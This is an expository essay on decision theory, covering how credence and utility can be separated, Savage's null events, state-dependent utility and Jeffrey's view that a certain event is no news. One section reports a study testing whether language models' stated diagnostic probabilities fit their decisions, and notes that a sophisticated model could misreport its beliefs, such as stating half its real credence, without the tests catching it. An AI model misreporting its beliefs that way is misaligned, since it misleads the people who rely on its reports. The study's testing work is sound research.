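# Certainty and indifference: whether an agent can be sure an outcome will occur and give it little weight

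## Belief, value and weight in a decision

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She ignores the chance that a fallen tree will block the path because she thinks it very unlikely. She also ignores a football match that evening in a city she has no plans to visit. She is certain the match will take place, so she must be ignoring it for some reason other than its probability.

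Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit with one another and with her choices. In its standard form, it represents belief and desire by two separate numbers. An agent can give an outcome little weight because she thinks it unlikely or because she does not care about it. She also seems easily able to be sure that an outcome will occur and consistently treat it as unimportant when the outcome is, say, the result of a football match. This is less clear when everything she could do or enjoy lies inside the outcome she is sure of, and some physicists and philosophers believe in worlds where every possible outcome is certain to occur somewhere.

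### Credence and utility

An agent's credence in a claim is how confident she is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she has credence 1 in an outcome, she is certain of it, and if she has credence 0.5, she thinks it as likely as not. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) took the strength of a belief to be how far a person would act on it in circumstances where it was relevant. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because people often have practically no feeling about the beliefs they hold most firmly, since nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted. The walker's belief about the match doesn't affect what she does this morning, but it would if a friend offered her a bet on whether the clubs would play, or if her route went past the stadium.

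Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is to the agent. It need not measure pleasure or money, or be selfish, since a parent can rank her child's safety above her own. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful.

To find an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the credence that the act will lead to it, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She has credence 0.6 that it will rain. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Without it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it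 does not (utility 10).

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so by this standard she should take it.

Credence enters the sum only as a multiplier of utility. If it rains, she is better off by 5 for having the umbrella, and multiplying by her credence of 0.6 gives 3 in favour of taking it. If it stays dry, she is worse off by 5, and multiplying by her credence of 0.4 gives 2 against. The balance of 1 is the difference between the two totals in the table. Ramsey defined degree of belief as the fraction that multiplies any goods and bads that depend on the claim being true.

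Two people with the same credences can choose differently. Suppose a hardier walker shares the first walker's credences and ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but minds the rain less. For her, getting wet has utility 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry and unburdened 8. If it rains, the umbrella makes her better off by 2, which counts for 1.2 when multiplied by her credence of 0.6. If it stays dry, the umbrella makes her worse off by 4, which counts for 1.6 when multiplied by 0.4. She therefore leaves it at home.

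Certainty is the case in which the multiplier is 1. If the first walker becomes certain of rain, only the rain column counts, and it counts in full, so the comparison is 5 against 0. If she were equally content in the rain with and without the umbrella, the difference between the two options would be 0. Multiplying that difference by 1 would leave it at 0, so her certainty of rain would not favor either option.

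The football match drops out of her decision for a different reason, which would apply even if she cared about it. Suppose she is a supporter and the match adds 3 to the value of her day whatever else happens. It then adds 3 to all four outcomes in the table, because the clubs will play whether or not she carries an umbrella. The expected utilities become 8 with the umbrella and 7 without it, so carrying it is still better by 1. If she dreaded the match, subtracting 3 from all four outcomes would leave the same difference. Her ignoring an outcome she is certain of therefore doesn't show that she doesn't care about it. She may ignore it only because none of her options affects it.

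### Importance and desirability

An event is important for a decision to the extent that what happens in it counts toward the choice, and desirable to the extent that it would be good to learn that it occurs. The two are easy to confuse because people use "care" for both.

Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and she can choose a ticket that pays a dollar on heads or one that pays a dollar on tails. If her utility is 1 for getting the dollar and 0 for getting nothing, the heads ticket has an expected utility of 0.9 and the tails ticket 0.1, so she prefers the heads ticket. In her choice, what happens to her on heads counts nine times as much as what happens to her on tails. This doesn't mean she wants the coin to land heads. Before anyone offered her a ticket, she had no preference about how it landed and would not have paid a cent to have it turned over.

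If seeing heads is also worth 5 to her, whichever ticket she holds, the heads ticket has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, and the tails ticket has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The heads ticket is still ahead by 0.8, because her liking for heads raises the value of both tickets by the same amount. A horror of heads would lower both equally and also leave the difference unchanged. Desirability adds the same amount to every outcome in an event, while importance multiplies the differences between those outcomes.

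The example assumes that a dollar is worth as much to her if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same assumption before it uses an agent's choice between two such tickets to infer which side of a coin she thinks more likely. Without the assumption, she might prefer the heads ticket because a dollar would do her more good if the coin landed heads.

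An undesirable outcome can also have more weight in a decision than a desirable one. The first walker would prefer a dry day, but rain has the greater weight in her decision and settles it. Similarly, people pack much of a first-aid kit for events they hope will not occur.

### Three ways of being indifferent

Someone who says she is indifferent to an event she is certain will occur can mean three different things, and whether her indifference is compatible with her certainty depends on which she means.

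An agent who says she gives an outcome little weight may mean that she does not mind whether it occurs. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) gives the example of a dust storm on Mars, which has no bearing on anyone's earthly concerns. Ramsey's test for this attitude compares two possible worlds that differ only in whether the event occurs. An indifferent agent always values the two worlds equally. She can hear from an observatory that the storm is certain and have no reason to revise her attitude, because the news is about which world she is in and doesn't change how she values either one.

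However, this sort of indifference does not affect how much weight the event carries. The agent with the coin did not mind whether it landed heads, yet heads carried nine tenths of the weight in her choice of ticket. If a friend bets a dinner on the Martian storm, what happens if there is a storm begins to matter too. Bradley notes that no event is neutral with respect to every prospect, because something else can come to depend on any event.

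The agent may instead mean that she does not care what she gets if the event occurs. Suppose a gardener rents an allotment and knows that the council may end her lease in the spring. If it does, bulldozers will clear the plot, and she does not care whether they flatten beans or roses. She therefore decides what to plant by thinking only about the case in which the lease continues, even if she believes that it will probably end. For this decision, the end of the lease is like what decision theorists call a null event, one such that the agent is indifferent between any two acts whose results differ only if it occurs. She may still care very much whether the lease ends. This is the reverse of the coin case, in which the agent did not care which side came up but did care what she got when it did.

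Suppose the gardener has credence 0.7 that the lease will end, and is indifferent between beans and roses if it does. That possibility contributes 0.7 times 0 to the comparison, so her choice depends entirely on which she prefers if the lease continues. She would choose the same way if her credence that it continues were 0.03 instead of 0.3. If she becomes certain that the lease will end, that credence falls to 0, and beans and roses have equal value for her. Her attitudes are consistent, but they give her no reason to choose one over the other. More generally, an agent who is certain of an event and indifferent to everything that happens in it has no preference between any two acts. An agent who does prefer some acts to others must therefore either be less than certain of the event or care about some of what happens in it.

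Third, she may mean that the event will happen but is only one part of the world, and that she gives that part a small share of her concern. For example, a cook is making a single pot of soup for ten guests. Nine of them like it peppery and one likes it mild. The cook is certain that the tenth guest will eat the soup. If she cares equally about all ten guests, and their preferences are equally strong, the case for pepper outweighs the case against it by 0.9 to 0.1. These are the same figures as in the coin example, but here nothing is uncertain. The tenth guest's preference has a weight of 0.1 because that guest is one of the ten people the cook is trying to please.

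An outcome with a small weight can still decide a choice if enough is at stake. If pepper would make the tenth guest ill, and this would be twenty times as bad for him as bland soup would be for any of the others, the cook should compare 0.1 × 20 = 2 with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and leave the pepper out. So an agent can be certain of an outcome and give it little weight, provided that she can give the rest of her weight to other outcomes. The gardener with the council's letter had no other outcome to give weight to. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves, 2003) applies weights like the cook's, which form a caring measure, to an agent who is certain that every result of a quantum measurement will occur in some branch of the world.

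### Consistent and reasonable

An agent's attitudes are consistent when they do not conflict. For preferences this means, among other things, that they do not run in a circle. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would pay a little to swap each holiday for the one she prefers, and after three payments she would be back with the holiday she began with. For credences it means that they obey the laws of probability. If the walker had credence 0.6 both that it will rain and that it will not, she would think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for one that pays a dollar if it does not. If she bought both, she would spend $1.20 to receive one dollar, whatever the weather. Ramsey wrote that a cunning better could take advantage of such a person, who would lose in any event. He also thought it absurd that such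 a person's choices would depend on exactly how the options were put.

None of this settles what she should believe or want in the first place. Ramsey accepted that a man may start with any expectations he likes about drawing a white or a black ball from an urn, as long as they are consistent. A man might see the 90% coin land heads in ninety tosses out of a hundred and still have credence 0.99 that the next toss will be tails. Most people would call him unreasonable, but as long as his credence in heads is 0.01, no set of bets at his odds is sure to cost him money.

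Standard decision theory deliberately requires only consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what desires are appropriate and what beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. According to *Rationality of Belief*, a paper on how economists treat beliefs, economics and decision theory adopted the same modest standard for beliefs as for tastes, partly to avoid ruling out beliefs that might seem strange. Ramsey thought consistency was not enough. He wanted beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with one another, and he ultimately identified reasonable opinion with the opinion of an ideal person in similar circumstances.

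Credences, then, can at least be judged against something outside the agent. It is harder to say what the weights that express how much she cares could be judged against. Suppose that the cook gives the tenth guest no weight because his surname begins with R, and divides her concern equally among the other nine. Her preferences about soup can still be perfectly consistent, so if he thinks she has gone wrong, he will have to find some fault in them other than inconsistency.

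## Why choices alone do not separate disbelief from indifference

A cook who knows that ten guests are coming but gives the tenth no weight makes the soup that the other nine prefer. She would make the same soup if she thought he wasn't coming. Someone who saw only the soup could not tell whether she didn't expect him or didn't care what he liked. Much of decision theory nonetheless tries to infer what agents believe from what they choose.

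### Reading credences from bets

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this method its standard form. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage describes a man who has just taken two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white. To find out which egg he thinks is more likely to be good, an observer asks him to pick one and promises him a dollar if it is good. She also promises to replace both eggs with guaranteed ones, whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it is more likely to be good.

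Because of the replacement eggs, the man gets the same breakfast whichever egg is bad, so he has no reason to value the dollar more in one case than in the other.

Such comparisons can also measure credence numerically. Suppose the man can stake the dollar on the brown egg or on drawing a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. If he prefers the egg when 79 of the balls are red and the urn when 81 are, his credence that the egg is good is about 0.8. Savage did not need an urn, because he assumed a person can divide the possibilities into smaller and smaller events and use those for comparison.

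The method only works if the prize makes no difference to which event the agent bets on. Savage made this a postulate of his theory. He thought it would be unreasonable for the man to switch eggs because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny. Another postulate requires an agent who prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference given any event that is not null.

Savage calls an event E null for an agent if she is indifferent between any two acts whose results differ only if E occurs. She would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1,000 if E occurs, or to cancel a $1,000 debt that falls due only if E occurs.

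This definition does not mention belief, but Savage took a null event to be one that the agent considers virtually impossible, and his method gives it credence 0. He made an exception for an agent who is indifferent between all acts. Every event is null for her, including the event that something happens, which she can hardly think impossible. Savage interpreted this to mean that "the person simply doesn't care what happens to him." He found the case uninteresting and excluded it with a postulate that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another.

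The same explanation can apply to part of the world, as it did to the gardener's plot if her lease ended. Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that Savage could not have excluded such cases by requiring an agent to have some preference within every possible event, because the agent could then never have credence 0 in anything possible.

### Two agents who make the same bets

Suppose Ada has credence 1/10 in E and values a dollar equally whether or not E occurs. Beth has credence 1/2 in E, but a dollar is worth one ninth as much to her if E occurs as it is if E doesn't. For both of them, each extra dollar adds as much value as the one before. The weight each gives to a dollar in an event is her credence in that event multiplied by the value of a dollar to her if it occurs.

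| | Ada | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a dollar if E occurs | 1/10 × 1 = 1/10 | 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 |
| Weight of a dollar if E does not occur | 9/10 × 1 = 9/10 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Ratio of the two weights | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

A bookmaker offers Ada and Beth each a ticket that pays $10 if E occurs and costs $1 if it does not. Ada accepts because 10 × 1/10 is more than 1 × 9/10. Beth accepts because 10 × 1/18 is more than 1 × 1/2. If the prize is $8, both refuse, and if it is $9, neither minds either way. They also agree about every other bet on E. Savage's method therefore gives both of them a credence of 1/10, which is correct only for Ada.

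Many other agents would make these bets. One has credence 1/4 in E and values a dollar if E occurs at a third of its value otherwise. Another has credence 9/10 and values it at 1/81. In general, if an agent has credence p in E and values a dollar if E occurs at r times its value otherwise, she weighs E against not-E in the ratio p × r to 1 − p. Any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits the ratio of 1 to 9 with a suitable r.

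Now suppose that money in E matters less and less to Beth, while her credence in E stays at 1/2. When a dollar in E is worth 1/99 of a dollar elsewhere, she bets like someone with credence 1/100, and when it is worth 1/999, like someone with credence 1/1,000. When it is worth nothing, E is null for her, and she bets as if E could never happen, though she still thinks it as likely as not. She would bet the same way at any credence below 1. At credence 1, she would have no other event to give weight to.

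In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed how general the problem is. If utility can be state-dependent, so that the same prize may be worth more in some states of the world than in others, many pairs of credences and utilities fit the same preferences. Baccelli gives a recipe for constructing them, which he takes from the economist Edi Karni. Start with an agent who has credence π(s) in each state s and utility u(s, x) for a prize x in that state. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state, then multiply the credence by it and divide the utility by it:

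σ(s) = π(s)a(s) / Σₜ π(t)a(t)

w(s, x) = u(s, x) / a(s)

Dividing by the sum in the first line only makes the new credences add up to 1. When σ(s) multiplies w(s, x), the two a(s) factors cancel, leaving the old product of credence and utility divided by that sum. Every act's expected utility is therefore divided by the same positive number, so the acts keep their order. Setting a(s) to 9 for E and 1 for not-E turns Ada's credences and utilities into Beth's.

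Savage did prove that his postulates lead to a single set of credences, but they are unique only if a prize is assumed to have the same utility in every state. The postulates guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits the agent's preferences, but not that this function is hers. Beth satisfies all of the postulates. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) shows that merely dropping the requirement of state-independence leaves an agent's credences and utilities extremely underdetermined by her preferences.

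If an agent prefers one act to another and their results differ only where E occurs, she must have some credence in E, because a credence of 0 would cancel any difference between the results. According to Baccelli, this is the only conclusion about her credences that follows with certainty from her preferences. In particular, we cannot conclude that she disbelieves E just because E is null.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two descriptions of an agent can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, so Ada and Beth may really differ even if no bet can distinguish them. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to learn from Ada or Beth. Baccelli imagines a foreigner who needs to predict an election and consults a local expert. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster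 that she would not care about any money she collected afterwards. If the foreigner infers her opinion from her bets, he will be badly misled.

### The man whose wife faces an operation

The best-known example comes from the economist Robert Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987), which Jacques Drèze included in a collection of essays. A Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill, and an operation will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's telling, Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his honest opinion before deciding whether to have it. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result to find out what he thinks.

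Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to her death. In each, the utility of money if she lives equals the number of dollars.

Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that nothing would matter to him if she died. Her death is then a null event, and Savage's method gives it credence 0. If he would instead enjoy everything half as much after her death, the method gives her death credence 1/3, because a dollar paid if she dies counts for 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and a dollar paid if she lives counts for 1/2. In both cases his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the theorist could not detect the mistake from his bets.

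Other reactions would show up in his bets. Suppose he still thinks her chance is even, but would be more cautious without her, with the utility of money after her death being the square root of the number of dollars. The theorist lets him stake a prize either on her death or on a combined event, with credence 1/10, that she lives and a spinner stops in a particular fifth of its dial. For a prize of $100, the combined event is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 and her death 1/2 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the combined event. For a prize of $9, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets on her death. His choice of event depends on the size of the prize, which violates Savage's postulate. Baccelli does not think this makes him irrational, since a bereaved man can reasonably be more careful with money.

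In the last case he would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden, so he would prefer a worthless ticket to one that paid him if she died. Someone who inferred his beliefs from this preference would conclude that he thought her death less likely than something impossible.

Savage answered Aumann that the example misdescribes the outcomes. Mr. Smith's bets lead to $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, rather than simply to $50, and he may value these differently without valuing any single outcome differently in different states. Savage had treated a more everyday case the same way in his book. A man going to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He buys the suit, but would buy the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage says that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a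 beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning the suit.

This is a natural way to describe what Mr. Smith cares about, but it makes his credences harder to measure. Savage's method ranks outcomes by comparing acts that give the same outcome in every state. One such act would give Mr. Smith $50 and a living wife even in the states where the operation kills her. Nobody could offer him that, and it is hard to say what it would mean for him to prefer it. Baccelli also objects that redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that money is worth more or less to people depending on their health, and we should be able to express that assumption in a theory of credence.

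### What it would take to tell them apart

Many purposes don't require separating credence from utility. An insurer can predict which policies Mr. Smith will buy from the product of the two, and some decision theorists have proposed settling for that. But Mrs. Smith wants to know her chances, and she can't work those out from the product alone.

Changing the prize works if the new prize is worth the same to the bettor whether or not the event occurs, but her bets alone cannot establish that. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi notes that someone's willingness to bet dollars on hyperinflation is a poor guide to how likely she thinks it is, because the dollars would be worth little if she won. He considers using a piece of chocolate instead, and then a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. He finds that even the planet fails for some questions.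 If she is betting on how many alien civilizations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less to her in a universe that already has a great many. For the Mr. Smith who would be devastated, no prize would work, because nothing would matter to him if his wife died.

In 1961, Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence the event they are betting on. His example was an archer who can miss a target on purpose if someone offers him $100 for missing. The bet is therefore a poor measure of how accurate he thinks he is, but it can provide evidence about his utilities. Suppose that aiming to miss is no more trouble to him than aiming to hit, and that he has no preference between them when a hit pays $10 and a miss pays $30, or when a hit pays $20 and a miss pays $60. Then an extra $10 after a hit is worth as much to him as an extra $30 after a miss. An observer who only saw him bet on events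 outside his control could not have learned this.

To infer the archer's credences, the observer would still have to work out how each bet changes his aim. She would also have to assume that he has some control over the result, but Mr. Smith has no influence over whether his wife survives, and an economist who forecasts a recession may have none over whether one occurs.

Karni and David Schmeidler asked instead for preferences between imagined outcomes. Suppose that with no money, neither Ada nor Beth would mind whether E occurred. Each compares having $90 when E has occurred with having $10 when it has not. Ada prefers the $90, but Beth finds the two equally good, so a dollar in E must be worth a ninth as much to her as a dollar in not-E. Since it is given in each situation whether E has occurred, neither woman's credence in E affects her answer. The observer can then divide Beth's betting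 ratio of 1/9 by the relative value of 1/9 and get 1, so she thinks E and not-E equally likely. The full method also uses lotteries over such situations, with the chances stated in advance.

The agent has to compare situations with different stated chances of E. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, credits Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind with showing in 1983 how to recover unique credences from the preferences an agent would have under one hypothetical set of probabilities. Baccelli, drawing on later work by Karni and Philippe Mongin, says that this isn't enough. If an observer tells Beth to suppose that E has a chance of 1/2 and she still gives it little weight, her preferences under that one supposition cannot show whether she cares less about money in E or hasn't fully accepted the supposition.

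No one could offer an agent these comparisons as actual choices. Mr. Smith cannot be given a choice between $100 with his wife certainly cured and nothing with his wife certainly dead, because he cannot act on both certainties at once. The observer has to rely on what Mr. Smith says he would prefer or can imagine preferring. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the agent cannot influence the event. This would be a serious concession for economists who hold that preferences should be as observable as choices.

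With that concession, an observer can tell whether an event is null because of disbelief or because of indifference. If Mr. Smith is sure that the operation will succeed, he will still prefer $100 to nothing in the imagined situation where it has failed. If he would be too devastated by a failure to care about money, he will be indifferent between the two in that situation. Baccelli calls the event cognitively null in the first case and conatively null in the second. But this method cannot reveal the devastated man's credence that the operation will fail, because any credence multiplied by a utility difference of 0 gives 0.

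In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that several sets of credences fit an agent's preferences when utility depends on events, and they offer a reason from economic theory for selecting one. The selection may be useful to economists, but it does not assure Mrs. Smith that the selected credences are her husband's.

She could also ask him. This assumes that he knows what he believes, that he will answer sincerely, and that he acts on the belief he reports. Savage opposed direct questioning. He noted that many people doubted whether "more probable to me than" had a clear enough meaning, and thought that a state of mind found only in what people said was irrelevant to a theory of decision. He preferred to ask people what they would do in a given situation. Here, that works no better than watching Mr. Smith bet, since the devastated Mr. Smith would truthfully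 answer that he would never bet on his wife's death.

### Beliefs reported by language models

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they ask AI language models for probabilities. A model can state how likely a patient is to have a disease and also recommend a diagnosis, but the two answers may have little to do with each other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions could have come from an agent that believed the probabilities the model reported.

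The study used four diagnostic tasks, concerning structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at both minimal and high reasoning levels, which gave 16 combinations of task and model. Each task had 200 cases, and each case was run five times. The model gave its probability in one conversation and its decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other. Its options for the decision were to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

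Yamin and colleagues treated the weight a model gave to missing a disease or raising a false alarm as unknown. They allowed any utility that depended on the action and on whether the patient was ill, and they allowed some randomness in the choices. They did not let utility depend on the patient's symptoms as well, because one could then explain any pattern of decisions as a preference for making those diagnoses for patients with those symptoms, and could infer nothing about the model's beliefs.

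With that restriction, the reported probabilities must meet two conditions. First, they must contain all the information about the patient's condition that the model used in its decisions. Once an observer knows the reported probability, learning the decision should not help her predict whether the patient is ill. All 16 combinations failed this test, so the models' decisions reflected information that was missing from the reported probabilities.

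The size of the failure varied. Adding the decision to a statistical predictor that already used the reported probability reduced the predictor's error by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for DeepSeek and both settings of GPT-5. In half of the 16 combinations, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero or lay below it. The researchers concluded that the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

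The other condition is that, as the reported probability of illness rises, decisions move toward actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it. Six were consistent with a weaker version that also allows decisions to stay the same. The remaining one, Llama on the fever task, violated even the weaker version.

The researchers also checked whether a model gave the same probabilities when they told it they would score its answer for accuracy. Savage expected similar consistency from the man with the eggs, who should not change his mind when the prize changed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the new wording changed the answers about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama's answers considerably more.

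Passing the tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues say a pass is closer to a failure to refute the report, and that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs without being caught. A model that always reported half of its real credence could pass both tests. Its reports would contain the same information as its real credences and keep the same order, and an observer could explain its decisions by assuming it cared more about missing a disease than it really did.

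## What decision theory says about an event with probability one

Suppose an observer has determined what an agent believes, and the agent has credence 1 in an event E. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, learning that E has occurred is then neither good nor bad news for her. In Savage's theory, she can ignore what she would get if E occurs only if she is indifferent between all her options. Both proofs take only a few lines.

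### A certain event is no news

Jeffrey's theory, set out in *The Logic of Decision*, assigns every proposition a number, which he called its desirability. This includes propositions about things the agent cannot control, such as tomorrow's weather. On an interpretation that Savage suggested to Jeffrey, a proposition's desirability measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed turns this idea into the advice that agents should do what they most want to learn that they will do.

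Most propositions can come true in several ways, some better than others. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of these ways, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For a host who dislikes dogs, the news that a friend is coming to stay is more desirable the more likely she is to leave her dog at home.

The result about certain events comes from applying this rule to a tautology, T, which is true whatever happens. "E occurs or E does not occur" is an example. It can come true in two ways, so

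V(T) = P(E) × V(E) + P(not-E) × V(not-E)

where P is credence and V is desirability. If P(E) is 1, then P(not-E) is 0 and the right-hand side reduces to V(E). A certain event is therefore exactly as desirable as a tautology. Nobody learns anything from being told a tautology, so Jeffrey set its desirability at 0, with good news above 0 and bad news below it.

For example, a student is waiting for an exam result. Passing is worth 10 to her, failing is worth 0, and nothing else about the result matters. Before she hears, the value of her prospects is the average of 10 and 0, weighted by her credences in passing and failing. The news value of a result is how much learning it would change that value.

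| Credence in passing | Value of her prospects | News of a pass | News of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +1 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | +0.1 | −9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | undefined |

As she becomes more confident of passing, a pass would please her less and a failure would disappoint her more. When she is certain of passing, a pass is no news. The desirability of a failure is then undefined in Jeffrey's theory, because his formula weights each way of failing by its probability given that she fails, and this probability can't be calculated when her credence in failing is 0.

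In the 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley give the example of someone who is almost certain she will survive the day. She would not be very excited to hear that she will, but would be devastated to hear that she won't.

### A certain event cannot be negligible

Suppose E has credence 1 and is null, meaning that the agent is indifferent between any two acts whose results differ only if E occurs. For any two acts f and g, let h be the act that has the results of f if E occurs and those of g if it does not.

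| Act | Result if E occurs | Result if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | same as f | same as f |
| h | same as f | same as g |
| g | same as g | same as g |

The results of f and h differ only if E does not occur. The agent has credence 0 that E does not occur, so she is indifferent between f and h. The results of h and g differ only if E occurs, and E is null, so she is also indifferent between h and g. If she is consistent, she must be indifferent between f and g. Since f and g could be any acts, she has no preferences among acts.

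Savage listed the general fact behind this proof without proving it. Mayo-Wilson (2014) writes out the steps in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*. Savage excluded this agent by postulate.

The postulate does not show that complete indifference is inconsistent. Savage found it imaginable, especially when the theory covers only a narrow range of outcomes. The gardener who is certain to lose her plot is completely indifferent if the only outcomes are beans and roses. If we add the option of planting nothing and having the afternoon free, she may well prefer that. If she does, the end of the lease is no longer null, because she cares about some of what happens if it ends.

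The proof doesn't assume that a prize is worth the same whether or not E occurs, so it also applies to Mr. Smith, whose wife faced an operation. If he became certain that the operation would kill her, and nothing would matter to him after her death, he would have no reason to prefer any bet or other action to another.

If an agent has preferences, an event she is certain will occur has all the weight. In Savage's theory, her preferences given that event are the same as her unconditional preferences. Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The man asks himself whether he would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, and then whether he would buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win. If he were certain that the Republican would win, his answer to the first question would settle whether to buy.

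This applies only when E's occurring means that no results can fall outside E. The tenth guest is also certain to get supper, but that supper is only one of ten.

The proof also assumes that an event with credence 0 has no effect on the agent's preferences. Savage discusses an objection from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who considered a marksman shooting at a wall. The probability that an ideal point on the bullet will hit an ideal line on the wall is 0, but the point could hit the line. Koopman held that this event is more probable than an impossible one, even though both have probability 0. Savage replied that he did not think a person would definitely prefer a prize that depends on the point hitting the line to the same prize if it depends on an impossible event. He regarded how to treat such idealized cases as a matter of taste.

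If Koopman is right, the proof has an exception. Suppose the gardener has credence 1 that the lease will end, but still thinks it possible that the council will forget. She might plant roses in case the council forgets, since she has nothing to lose if it remembers. What happens if the lease ends would then have no effect on her choice of plants, even though she has credence 1 that it will end. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* criticizes Savage for not allowing events that are null only in comparison with others, and refers to richer systems of probability that do allow them. A gardener who used one of these systems could consistently ignore what happens if the lease ends, but her credence of 1 would no longer mean that she disregarded the alternative for every purpose.

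### No news, but full weight

The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Ahmed gives the example of someone choosing between bets on two horses, Red Cadeaux and Dunaden. A winning bet on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to him, a winning bet on Dunaden is worth 10, and a losing bet is worth 0. He is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25% confident that Dunaden will, so the bets have expected values of 6 and 2.5, and he should bet on Red Cadeaux.

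If he were instead certain that Red Cadeaux would win, he would compare 8 with 0. Everything he could gain by choosing well would come from that win, so it would have all the weight in his decision. But once he had placed the bet, hearing that the horse would win would not be good news, because his prospects would already be worth 8 and would stay at 8.

Neither result shows whether he cares which horse wins for reasons other than the bet. As with the dust storm on Mars, whether he cares does not depend on his credence. He can therefore be certain that Red Cadeaux will win, have no preference about which horse wins apart from the bet, and still give the victory full weight when choosing a bet.

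An event can be no news to an agent who still cares whether it occurs. Suppose an engineer has a solar-powered rover on Mars, and her neighbour has no interest in the planet. Both are certain that a dust storm is coming, so an announcement of the storm would be no news to either of them. But the engineer thinks a world without the storm would be much better, while her neighbour is indifferent, as she was before the forecast. When the storm was still uncertain, hearing that it was coming would have been bad news for the engineer and neither good nor bad news for her neighbour.

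### Dreading what is certain

Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true." Stefánsson and Bradley trace the idea to Plato's *Symposium*, in which Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not have. This may be plausible for good things, but people also dread things they are certain will happen. A man whose doctor convinces him that he will go blind doesn't become neutral about blindness, and he may dread it more than when it was only a possibility.

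Suppose keeping his sight is worth 0 to him and going blind is worth −100. Before the appointment he has credence 0.1 that he will go blind, so his prospects are worth −10. The diagnosis lowers them to −100, so it is very bad news, with a value of −90. Afterwards, blindness is still worth −100 to him, and it has the same value as the tautology only because his prospects have fallen to that level.

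The neutral value of the tautology can make this hard to see. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes an agent who thinks two worlds equally likely, one worth +1 to her and the other −1, so her prospects are worth 0. She then learns that she is in the worse world. If we keep the original scale, that world is still worth −1, and the tautology is now worth −1 too. If we keep the tautology at 0, we have to move the zero point down by 1, which makes the worse world worth 0 as well. On either scale, the world she is certain of has the same value as the tautology.

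The man can express his dread by keeping the original scale, or by judging the diagnosis from his earlier beliefs, under which it was worth −90. If he can't remember how confident he was, he might imagine not knowing whether he would go blind, but the news's value would then depend on the credence he imagined. If he imagined an even chance, the news would be worth −50 rather than −90. The difference in value between keeping and losing his sight is 100 whatever his credence, so it is a better measure of how much he minds.

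Some of his dread may also concern things he is still unsure about, such as when he will lose his sight and how well he will cope. News about these can be good or bad even though the blindness itself is certain. Desirability in Jeffrey's sense also does not measure emotion. A widow can grieve for years over a death that is no longer news to her.

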